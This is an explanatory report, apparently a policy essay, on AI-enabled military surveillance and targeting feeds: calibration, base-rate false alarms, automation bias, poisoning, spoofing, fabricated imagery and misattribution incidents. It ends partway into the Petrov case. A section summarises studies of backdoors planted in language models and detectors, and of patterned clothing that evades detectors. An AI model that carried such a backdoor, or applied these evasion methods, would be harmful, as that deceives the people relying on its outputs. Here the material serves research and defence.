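# Military Crisis Channels for AI-Enabled Surveillance and Targeting Data

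## Detection scores, false alarms and the people who read them

Militaries increasingly use AI to turn satellite, drone, radar and signals data into warnings and lists of possible targets. When the software is wrong, one state may blame another for something it did not do, and the two may need a crisis channel, such as a hotline between their defence ministries, to clear up the mistake. The software usually gives a confidence score with each detection instead of a plain yes or no. A radar or drone camera supplies a track, the record of one object over time, and a trained model adds a label and a score, such as "mobile missile launcher, 0.93". An AI-enabled feed is a continuing stream of these labelled tracks. In Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, possible targets in live video appear inside a yellow box and analysts review the labels, according to *What Is Maven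 Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. When a government confronts a rival over something its sensors picked up, part of the evidence may be a confidence score, which is easy to misread.

### How a score becomes an alarm

A typical image classifier first gives each possible label a raw number on no particular scale. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each raw number and divides each result by their sum. Raw values of 5.0 for "launcher", 2.2 for "lorry" and 0.7 for "crane" become 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01. These scores look like probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that nothing guarantees they behave like probabilities, and in its worked example the network's scores were too close to 0 and 1. If launcher, lorry and crane are the only labels, an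 image of a combine harvester also gets three scores that add up to 1, and one of them may well be high.

Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which a track sets off an alarm. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a threshold of 0.9 catches 95 of every 100 real launchers and also flags 1 in every 100 harmless tracks. Lowering it to 0.7 might catch 99 of every 100 launchers but flag 5 in every 100 harmless tracks. Raising it to 0.99 might flag only 1 in every 2,000 harmless tracks but catch only 70 of every 100 launchers. With the same model, any change in the threshold that reduces missed threats adds false alarms.

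Where to set the alarm threshold depends on the harm each kind of error does. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on spotting malicious commands on computers, argues that it is better to have analysts sift through extra false positives than to risk missing a real attack. That advice is sound where a false alarm takes an analyst ten minutes to check, but less so where warning staff have only minutes in total, or where an alarm sets forces moving that the other side's sensors will then pick up.

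### What 0.93 means in two countries

A detector is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), which examines how object detectors perform in settings they did not train on, gives the example of a calibrated detector for which about 80% of the detections scored 0.8 are correct. In principle, an analyst can check this by gathering every detection with a score near 0.8, finding out what was really there, and counting how many were correct. In practice, it is hard to find out what was there when the objects belong to a rival who hides them.

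A score of 0.93 from one country's model may mean something different from a 0.93 from another's because one model is badly calibrated. The meanings can also differ when both models are perfectly calibrated on their own test images, if launchers were more common in one test set than in the other. Suppose half of country A's test images held a launcher, but only one in a hundred of country B's did. If both models are then used in a region where one track in 10,000 is a launcher, and everything else is equal, a score of 0.93 corresponds to a 0.13% chance of a launcher for A's model and about 12% for B's.

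A score of 0.93 means odds of roughly 13 to 1. Country A's model started from even odds, so the image multiplied the odds by 13. Country B's started from odds of 1 to 99, so the image had to multiply them by about 1,300 to reach the same score. If each multiplier is applied to the odds in the field, 1 to 9,999, the resulting odds differ by a factor of nearly 100, even though neither model is faulty. A government that sent its rival only the score over a hotline would therefore be telling it very little.

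### One launcher among 10,000 tracks

The same reasoning explains how a good detector can produce alarms that are nearly all false. Three quantities settle the matter. The base rate p is the share of all tracks that are the thing sought. The detection rate s is the share of real ones that set off an alarm. The false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless tracks that set one off, which is a different thing from the share of alarms that are false. Then:

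P(real | alarm) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The numerator counts real objects that trigger an alarm, and the denominator counts all alarms.

A hypothetical feed examines 10,000 tracks a day, one of which is a real launcher movement. It detects 95% of real movements (s) and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless tracks (f). On average, the real movement produces 0.95 alarms a day and the 9,999 harmless tracks produce 99.99, for a total of 100.94. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore 0.95 divided by 100.94, or about 0.9%.

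People tend to focus on the low false-alarm rate and forget how rare the target is, an error called the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* repeats a textbook example with the same numbers, in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and the test has a 1% false-positive rate. The researchers knew about the fallacy but still got far more false positives than they expected when they tried their own detector.

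Raising the detection rate hardly helps. Even if the system caught every launcher, only 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate about a hundredfold, to one harmless track in 10,500. A headline accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to whether an alarm is real. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on court tools that predict violence, finds that validation studies usually report how well a tool ranks cases across all thresholds, and rarely report how many of its alarms are right at the threshold in use. A defence ministry buying a detector would want to know the share of alarms that are right, calculated at the base rate it expects in the field.

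Real feeds can do much better than 0.9%, because many of the things they look for are common. Even so, the early detections of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind Maven Smart System, were wrong more than half the time in Somalia, where the targets included ordinary people and vehicles. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, Kraus (2026) adds that special operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Alarms from a feed with a poor record are hard to dismiss because the feed can still detect something important that people have missed.

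The base rate can also change in a crisis, when a rival may really be dispersing its launchers. If 100 of the 10,000 tracks are real movements instead of ten, the share of the same detector's alarms that are correct rises from 9% to 49%. Two governments can therefore disagree in good faith about how likely the same alarm is to be correct. The state that owns the launchers knows how many it has moved, but the state watching has to guess. How far the watcher should revise its guess after a reply from the owner depends on whether it can believe the reply.

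### When a second sensor helps

The usual remedy is to require confirmation from a second sensor. If the two sensors' errors are independent, both will flag the same harmless track only once in 10,000 times. The feed then produces about two joint alarms a day, each with a 47% probability of being real. Requiring a third independent sensor to confirm would raise that probability to 99%. But requiring confirmation also means missing more launchers. Two sensors that each catch 95% of launchers both catch the same one only 90% of the time, so the miss rate nearly doubles.

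All of this depends on the two sensors being independent. The table keeps the invented launcher case and varies only the chance that the second sensor repeats a false alarm made by the first.

| Chance that the second sensor repeats the first one's false alarm | Joint alarms a day | Chance that a joint alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1.9 | 47% |
| 10% | 10.9 | 8% |
| 50% | 50.9 | 1.8% |
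| 100% (same fault in both) | 100.9 | 0.9% |

Most of the benefit of a second sensor is gone by the second row of the table. If both sensors send their images to one model, or to two models trained on the same mislabelled images, the second result largely repeats the first and the figure stays near 0.9%, even though the operator sees two confirmations.

US missile warning has a rule against this. Under "dual phenomenology", two different sources must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before a retaliatory launch, and the US relies mainly on infrared satellites and radar for this, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. US Strategic Command also uses the principle to set the threat level when satellites detect a possible missile event, as the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile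 EW and NC3* describes. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and radar detects an echo from the missile's body, so few natural events would cause false alarms in both. A launcher leaving its garage doesn't produce two such distinct signatures, and software that merges many sources can hide how few of them are truly separate. US Central Command's version of Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024, as CSIS notes, citing Manson, but that total doesn't show how many were independent.

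Adding sources can even increase false alarms. A feed may add up many weak signs (radio silence, closed roads, fuel trucks) and raise an alarm when enough of them coincide. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, works through a system of this kind for screening people. It checks 1,000 indicators, each with a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person by coincidence, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person matches five on average and has a 0.0226% chance of reaching 15, which yields about 226 false alerts in a city of a million. At that rate, a feed checking 10,000 tracks a day would raise about two false alarms a day. If the number of indicators doubled to 2,000 and the threshold stayed at 15, the same formula would give a chance of about 8%, or more than 800 false alarms a day.

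That calculation treats the indicators as independent, but a single snowstorm can close the roads and silence the radios together. Pollanen shows that correlated indicators carry less information than the same number of independent ones. For example, a thousand successive readings with a correlation time of ten readings carry about as much information as fifty independent readings. Shared causes can also correlate errors across tracks. Pollanen concludes that this raises the chance of at least one false alert, which seems right only if the shared cause also raises the error rate for each track. If that rate stays fixed, the long-run number of false alarms does not change, but they cluster. A watch officer might see none for weeks and then forty in one night, which is roughly what the officer would expect an attack to look like. Pollanen's paper is a theoretical study of screening people,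 so it cannot establish how strongly errors correlate in military feeds.

### Conditions unlike the training data

Every figure so far assumes that s and f stay constant. Both are test measurements, and they apply only while conditions in use resemble those in the test.

An experimental US Air Force targeting program performed poorly when its sensor data changed. The Air Force trained it on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then gave it data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program was accurate perhaps 25% of the time while its stated confidence was 90%, and he blamed the training data (*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Defense One, December 2021). The gap between those two numbers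 is worse than the low accuracy, since a fall in confidence would at least have warned the operator. This evidence is limited to Simpson's remarks at an event about one program, with no test data attached.

Project Maven had a similar problem in the field. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms good enough for the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine they failed in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores there dropped to between 10% and 30%, and recovered only after the Americans collected new satellite images and the vendors retrained the models. Manson's figures do not separate missed objects from false alarms, so they cannot go into the formula. Her point that retraining took time matters more here, because commanders most want the software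 to work in the opening days of a war.

A crisis is likely to produce images unlike those a model was trained on. Forces disperse, move at night, hide under nets and bring out stored equipment. The watching side sends drones along new routes and takes pictures from odd angles in bad weather. Some of what those pictures show may be deliberate deception. The most important examples are missing from the training data, because the event has never happened or because the rival kept it from being photographed. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) call this the military's small data problem. They write that adversaries work hardest to conceal their most valuable capabilities, which are often rare to begin with, and that operators can sometimes, but not always, see a model getting worse.

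Recalibrating on the spot is difficult because the standard techniques need labelled examples from the new conditions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* warns that the error can also differ by region and by class of object, so a single correction may not work for both tanks and lorries. Research on driverless cars has found similar problems. In one test that *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews, recalibration in fog brought a detector's confidence closer to its actual accuracy, but the fog still reduced its ability to locate objects. In another, a detector moved to unfamiliar street scenes erred mostly by missing objects. Both teams had set their thresholds on familiar data, and neither could guarantee a miss rate once conditions changed. If detections stop during a snowstorm, a crew cannot tell from the feed alone whether the launchers have stayed at base or the detector is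 missing them.

### Whether people catch the errors

A person usually reads the alarm before any military response and may accept or doubt its label. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. The opposite error, rejecting good machine advice, is called algorithm aversion.

Two related experiments have measured both errors with a military task. In the first, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents saw a picture of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did this ten times, after five practice rounds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could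 change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds where they could. The modelled chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among respondents with the least AI background, peaked at 25% among those with a little more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. The pattern is plausible, but switching is a loose measure of bias because switching to correct advice is the right choice. There were also few experts, with only 25 of about 9,000 respondents answering both knowledge questions fully.

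For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. This time they counted errors directly, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful respondent could check the advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds that included it, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Those shares include rounds in which the advice was correct and so could not mislead anyone. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, based on a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, AI background and skill at the task.

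The cadets also responded to how the source was described, which is encouraging if the description is true. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told the source had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The public barely distinguished the two.

Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. This finding looks shaky. They write that they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer, but their 516 cadet rounds nearly match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44% with AI advice, or about 519). If they included all of those rounds, a cadet who answered correctly and kept the answer after the AI agreed was counted as averse to algorithms. The automation-bias figures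 do not have this problem, because a round counts towards them only if the respondent switched to a wrong answer.

It is doubtful how far these findings apply to a warning centre. The cadets were volunteers from a single course, 45% of those the course director invited. They took the survey three years after the public did, and ChatGPT was released in between. Michael Horowitz and his co-authors say they cannot prove that training made the difference. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

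The task leaves out much of what makes real alarms hard to handle. Participants could not make an error of omission, which means failing to act because the machine gave no alarm. A feed in a snowstorm makes that error likely. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied, so operators may stop checking a feed that has been accurate for months. A feed in which 99 out of 100 alarms are false should make them trust it less. After a false missile alert at the North American air defence command in November 1979, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman wrote in a memo that such alerts "are not a rare occurrence" and complained of complacency in handling them. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* quotes the memo.

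Evidence from actual operations is thin. Kraus recounts that one officer using Maven described agreeing with its detections in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to CSIS, the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. The detections may have been good, so fast acceptance does not prove bias. Testing for bias would require a record of what the operators accepted, what they rejected and what was actually there. Neither experiment tested serving warning crews in any country. A false alarm between two rivals can involve two such crews, one reading the faulty feed and another across the border seeing the first side react.

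## Poisoned, spoofed and fabricated data

A feed can also be wrong because somebody wants it to be. People often run four kinds of deception together, although each works at a different point. Data poisoning corrupts the examples from which a model learns. Evasion leaves the model intact and alters the object in front of the sensor, so that a model that usually works well gets this object wrong. Spoofing sends a sensor or navigation receiver a false signal that looks genuine. Fabrication puts invented pictures or reports into the public sources that analysts and their software collect. (Forging a message on a crisis channel is a separate problem, because it needs no feed at all.)

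| | Where it enters | What the operator sees | How long it can go unnoticed | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The training data, before the feed exists | A model that passes its tests and fails only on certain inputs | Until the failure appears or somebody audits the data, possibly years | The altered examples, if the developer kept them |
| Evasion | The scene in front of the sensor | Nothing, or a real object with the wrong label | Until somebody checks the image or another source | The recorded image and the object itself |
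| Spoofing | The sensor or receiver | A plausible object or position in the wrong place | Minutes to months | Impossible speeds, frozen positions, readings from other receivers nearby |
| Fabrication | Public sources | A convincing picture or report | Hours or days if genuine imagery is at hand, longer if not | Copied details, watermarks, no match with a real place |

### How many bad examples it takes

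The most quoted figure on poisoning is 250 documents, from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to create a backdoor, a hidden flaw that shows only when a trigger appears. In this study, the trigger was a phrase that made the model write gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

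Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have protected large models. In fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task, the number of bad examples also mattered most, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally unless the trigger is present.

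Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors, but they did not test whether any would survive the safety training that developers normally add. Retellings tend to overstate the result. The analyst Mark Ginsberg's Breaking Defense opinion piece, *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, states that only a full retrain removes such corruption. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to propaganda, a planted preference for one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the larger ones under 15%. The figure of 250 may not be constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity varies with model size and with how far training has run,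 though it measured damage to ordinary performance, not a hidden trigger.

None of those models was a military image detector, and an outsider would find it hard to poison a classified training set. Anthropic's summary of the 2025 study notes that access was already the attacker's main obstacle in the civilian case. But armed forces rarely build models from scratch. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) says military developers are adopting the civilian practice of building on open datasets and ready-made models, because working without them is very slow and sometimes impossible.

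Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tried to poison two common detectors so that a printed patch in a picture would make them report a military truck. With 20% of the training images poisoned, the attack worked at most 10% of the time. With 40% poisoned, it worked up to 52% of the time, but the detector's score on clean pictures fell from 94 to about 72 out of 100, a drop that any competent acceptance test would catch.

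The percentages are not very reassuring, because the dataset held only 1,456 images and even 40% of it is fewer than 600. If the number of bad examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for text, a few hundred images might also be enough to poison a far larger dataset, and they would lower its test score much less. Liezenga and colleagues could not check this because they had no large public set of military images.

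Given one clean picture of a vehicle and one poisoned one, their screening tool for training images rated the poisoned one as more suspicious 94% of the time. At scale, though, the base-rate problem recurs. If a million training images include 250 poisoned ones, a screen that wrongly flags 1% of the clean images produces about 10,000 false flags.

### Patterns that hide people from a detector

An attacker can evade a detector without access to its training data. In tests for *AdvTiles* (2026), patterned clothing fooled person detectors more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. People can easily spot many such patterns, so *VFACamou* (2026) presents a method designed to produce patterns that fool both a drone's detector and a human observer.

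That second aim may matter less than it seems, because when evasion works, the feed raises no alarm and nobody has a reason to open the image. Missing a target because the system raised no alarm is an error of omission, which the automation-bias experiments left out. The image survives, however, and an analyst who goes back to it later may find the soldier clearly visible.

Laboratory success rates probably overstate the danger to closed systems. An attacker who cannot test a printed pattern on the rival's model has to hope that one designed for other detectors will also work on it. Printed colours also do not affect radar.

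### Ships that never passed through Hormuz

Satellite navigation supplies the best public evidence of false signals, because interference with it affects thousands of civilians at once. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal with noise, and the crew can usually tell that they have lost their position. Spoofing is harder to notice. The engineer Zak Kassas writes in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* that a spoofed receiver appears to work normally. Ships then report the false position to others through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system that takes its positions from GPS.

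The war with Iran produced many such errors. On 28 February 2026, the day of the first US-Israeli strikes, interference disrupted more than 1,100 commercial ships. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that some appeared to be at airports or a nuclear power plant, which was obviously false. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes more believable false tracks from ten days later. Ships off the United Arab Emirates seemed to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz, but the tracking company MarineTraffic recognised the tracks as false because they did not match the ships' reported headings.

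Windward, an Israeli maritime intelligence company, found that 393 of the 642 transits through the strait logged in August, or 61%, never took place, according to PortNews' *Windward flags 1.24m false ship-to-ship meetings in bunker compliance warning*. Windward also counted 1.24 million false meetings between ships in the second quarter of 2026. Software that looks for arms transfers or sanctions evasion treats a meeting at sea as a warning sign, and false meetings look the same as real ones on an analyst's screen.

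These counts come from companies that sell protection against the problem, and the companies don't agree on what to count. Windward counted 1,100 ships in one day, while Lloyd's List Intelligence logged only 655 between the start of the war and 3 March. A measuring station on the Danish island of Bornholm, which has no commercial interest in the results, also shows a rise. Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026) reports that the station had recorded 30 cases of interference by August 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025.

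Ships can also falsify their own position data. At least 12 sanctioned Russian tankers in the Black Sea used identical devices to broadcast false positions, and six of them broadcast two positions at once, according to h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026), which relays an investigation by Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London. The spoofing was detectable because the coordinates stayed exactly the same, whereas a real ship drifts a little even at anchor, and because the data for all the ships froze at 08:13 UTC.

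Much of this also applies to military feeds that monitor the sea, because they track the same merchant ships. Military receivers are better protected than civilian ones because they can use encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to counterfeit, though strong noise can still drown them out. But not all army equipment has such a receiver. A former head of UK Space Command told a parliamentary hearing that about 3,000 systems in a British army brigade rely on space (The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026)). A drone that accepts a false position could photograph a real launcher, label it correctly and place it on the wrong side of a border.

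### A fake picture of real damage

Early in the same war, the Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, posted a satellite image that it said showed a US radar in Qatar completely destroyed. Researchers traced the image to a 2025 Google Earth picture of a base in Bahrain, altered with AI. A row of parked cars was in the same position in both, according to The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (2026). However, commercial images from Planet Labs showed that the radar in Qatar had been damaged, according to a Financial Times analysis cited in Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war*. An analyst who spotted the fake would therefore have been wrong to conclude that the radar was intact.

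The clues that expose such fakes are mostly mistakes a careful state could avoid. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* found that an image of a "destroyed" US base carried an invisible watermark from Google's AI tools and matched no real base in Kuwait. An intelligence service would use software that adds no watermark and start from a picture of the right base. Comparison with genuine imagery is more reliable, but Ginsberg notes that the US government has pressed satellite companies to limit what they publish and that several have complied. That may protect troops, but it also leaves outsiders with fewer genuine images to compare with suspected fakes.

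A military with its own satellites can check a doubtful image by taking another. It is more vulnerable to false data in the open-source material that it combines with its own collection. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) warns that platforms such as Maven could base recommendations on invented events, such as deployments shown in fake satellite images, and calls for trained people on the ground as a check. Krohley describes no case in which fabricated data reached a targeting system, so this risk remains only plausible.

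### Who did it, if anyone did

On the evening of 9 November 2026, interference disrupted the satellite navigation of about 140 airliners over and around the North Sea for roughly 20 minutes. A Russian warship was escorting three sanctioned freighters past the area. James Droxford, a former British naval intelligence officer, called the escort "almost certainly the origin" and thought it was trying to deter Western surveillance of the convoy. Freedom Bunker's *‘First Time This Far West’* (2026), which draws on The Telegraph, reports that Hexbird, the group that traced the transmission, would neither name the convoy as the source nor rule it out. Two weeks later, public evidence still had not established the source, even though the location and time were known and there was an obvious suspect.

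The source of GPS interference is not always obvious. In January 2026, ships approaching Long Beach, California, lost GPS late at night, and one container ship's reported speed jumped above 100 knots. The United States probably caused the interference itself. Minutes of a harbour safety meeting six days later listed a GPS test as the likely cause, and *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) points to a particular test off Point Mugu, though not with certainty. The Coast Guard publishes a monthly schedule of such tests, but many mariners may not have known about this one. Had a Chinese research ship been nearby that night, it might have been suspected in the six days before the likely cause was recorded.

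Third parties add to the confusion. Smugglers and illegal fishing fleets fake their positions to avoid inspection. The Russian tankers seem to have been hiding mainly from Ukrainian strikes and Western sanctions, yet they put the same false ships into every navy's picture of the Black Sea.

Spoofing can make the victim look like the offender. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, relayed speculation that Iran may have used spoofing to draw ships into its waters without their crews knowing. If so, the crews' displays would have shown them in open sea while Iranian radar showed them in Iranian waters, and each side would have had data to support its account.

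Poisoning is the hardest of the four to tell from ordinary error. In the TNO experiment, the poisoned detectors often mislabelled clean pictures at least as frequently as pictures with the patch. Liezenga and colleagues could not easily separate the effect of the patch from the effect of bad labels, even though they had planted both, and a defence ministry would know far less. The US Air Force program that stayed confident while it was mostly wrong had an innocent explanation, but a poisoned model could behave the same way. Investigators who found corrupted images in a public dataset could not tell from the images who put them there or whether that person was targeting the ministry.

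### What states might agree to give up

Most rivals would refuse to promise never to deceive each other's feeds, because they would expect to lose soldiers by giving up camouflage, jamming and spoofing. The Hague Regulations of 1907 permit ruses of war, and the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation among the lawful ones. A pattern that hides a tank from a drone's detector would ordinarily count as camouflage. Jamming and spoofing have also become standard protection. Faragher told Hunt that they are an "easy, straightforward shield" against drones, and Kassas adds that forces use GPS disruption to degrade surveillance.

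Those rules govern armed conflict, but even a promise limited to peacetime would require a state to stop hiding its forces when it most feared an attack. If the Russian escort did cause the North Sea interference, it was doing in peacetime what the promise would forbid.

A narrower proposal would put only nuclear-warning systems off limits. Nuclear-armed states would pledge not to aim corrupted data, false signals or invented evidence at the satellites, radars and software that warn of a missile attack. Treaty bans on interfering with monitoring satellites offer a partial precedent, but a pledge covering AI-enabled warning feeds is only a proposal.

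The case for this pledge rests on self-interest. Fooling a rival's drone may save a tank, but feeding false signs of a missile attack to a rival's warning centre could provoke a real one. Self-interest does not rule out blinding the centre, because a state planning a first strike would gain a great deal by hiding its launches, and its pledge would be least reliable when it mattered most. The pledge is therefore believable as a promise not to create false alarms, but much less so as a promise not to hide an attack.

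The pledge would also have to cover systems that detect a launch but exclude those that look for the launcher beforehand. States with mobile nuclear missiles hide them so that no first strike can destroy them all, and they will keep using nets and decoys against any feed used to find launchers. Even this distinction is imperfect, because the infrared satellites that would warn of a nuclear attack also detect conventional missiles, and a country firing conventional missiles has a strong reason to want those satellites blinded.

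Data poisoning is hard to limit to particular systems. A state that plants corrupted images in a public dataset cannot control which contractors download them or what they build. To be sure of keeping a promise not to interfere with nuclear warning systems, it would have to stop poisoning public data altogether, a much larger concession than the one it signed.

Verification would be weak for the reasons the Long Beach and TNO cases illustrate. The pledge could even make an ordinary fault more alarming, since a ministry whose warning software failed after a bad update might suspect a broken promise. But the pledge could help prevent accidental false alarms. An intelligence service that enters a rival's warning network only to look around could set one off, and the pledge would give its own government grounds to keep it out. The objection that the credible half of the pledge forbids something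 nobody wants to do is therefore strong but not decisive. The pledge would not bind criminals or states outside it, and it would not protect feeds that track launchers, ships and troops.

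## Misattribution and the path from a wrong reading to a military response

A wrong reading, whether it comes from a fault or from deception, affects another country when somebody acts on it. People or software can misattribute a signal in three ways. They can mistake the object, taking a lorry for a missile launcher. They can identify the event correctly but blame the wrong actor. For example, a navy might blame a Chinese ship for jamming that its own forces caused. Or they can identify the event and the actor correctly but misjudge the intention, reading an exercise as preparation for an invasion.

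Mistakes about what an object is, who took an action, and why they took it require different evidence to correct. A second sensor can often identify the object. Finding out who was responsible may take days, and the evidence may be in the accuser's own records. Sensors can't detect intent, and the government whose intent is in question may have reason to lie about it.

A mistake about what an object is, who operates it or what it is doing often leads to the other two. On 1 September 1983, Soviet radar operators were tracking an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane near Kamchatka when a Korean airliner strayed across its path. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, the radar system lost the RC-135 and picked up the airliner. Because the Soviet air defences mistook the airliner for the RC-135, they also mistook its flight for an American spy mission. A fighter pilot shot the airliner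 down, killing all 269 people on board.

### How an airliner became an F-14

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai with about 290 people on board. Seven minutes later, the cruiser's crew shot it down. Bandar Abbas was both a civilian and a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there.

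Aircraft carry transponders that reply to a radio query with a code. Civilian aircraft reply in what the US Navy calls Mode III, while military aircraft can also reply in Mode II. Flight 655 sent only a Mode III code. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs how the crew came to attribute a Mode II code to it as well. The sailor in charge of identification selected the airliner's track as it left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the aircraft, but the "gate", the area from which the console accepted transponder replies, stayed at Bandar Abbas because operators had to move it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there probably replied to the query, and its reply reached the ship through a layer of air that was carrying radio signals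 unusually far. The console showed a Mode II code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s, and the sailor announced an F-14.

The captain, Will Rogers, then told his superior in the Gulf by voice that an F-14 was approaching. The superior had no data link to check this, and agreed that Rogers could fire if a warning failed. In its warnings, the crew addressed the plane as an "Iranian fighter" on the military emergency frequency and as an unidentified aircraft, with its course and speed, on the civilian one. Nobody answered, probably because the pilot was too busy to monitor the civilian frequency, and Rogers took the silence as a sign of hostility.

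Shortly before Rogers fired, a sailor reported that the aircraft was descending. It was actually climbing, as the ship's Aegis combat system showed. Aegis had never recorded a Mode II reply from it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer alone. The error was nearly the reverse of automation bias. Navy medical advisers suggested that the sailor, already convinced that he was watching an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

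Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, explains the report of a descent differently. The airliner's track was first numbered 4474, but the computer later changed it to 4131 and gave 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, the crew correctly told him that it was descending. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up between track numbers, but his own timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 about two minutes before the launch and getting an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, when its actual speed was about 380. This fits Cox's account, but the account does not explain why several of the crew also remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet.

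Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, denied that the false Mode II reading was critical. Without it, he argued, the aircraft would have remained an "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He may have been right about the procedure, since the crew had marked the aircraft as a presumed enemy when it crossed the coast. But Commander David Carlson of the nearby USS Sides, who had also heard the F-14 label, judged from the steady climb and the lack of fighter radar signals that it was an airliner. Carlson's task was easier because he was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for his ship. He did not share his assessment because he assumed the Vincennes, with its better radar, had better information.

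### Why Petrov doubted the satellites

Less than four weeks after the Korean airliner was destroyed, a siren sounded in the control centre for the Soviet Union's missile-warning satellites. The system reported one launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

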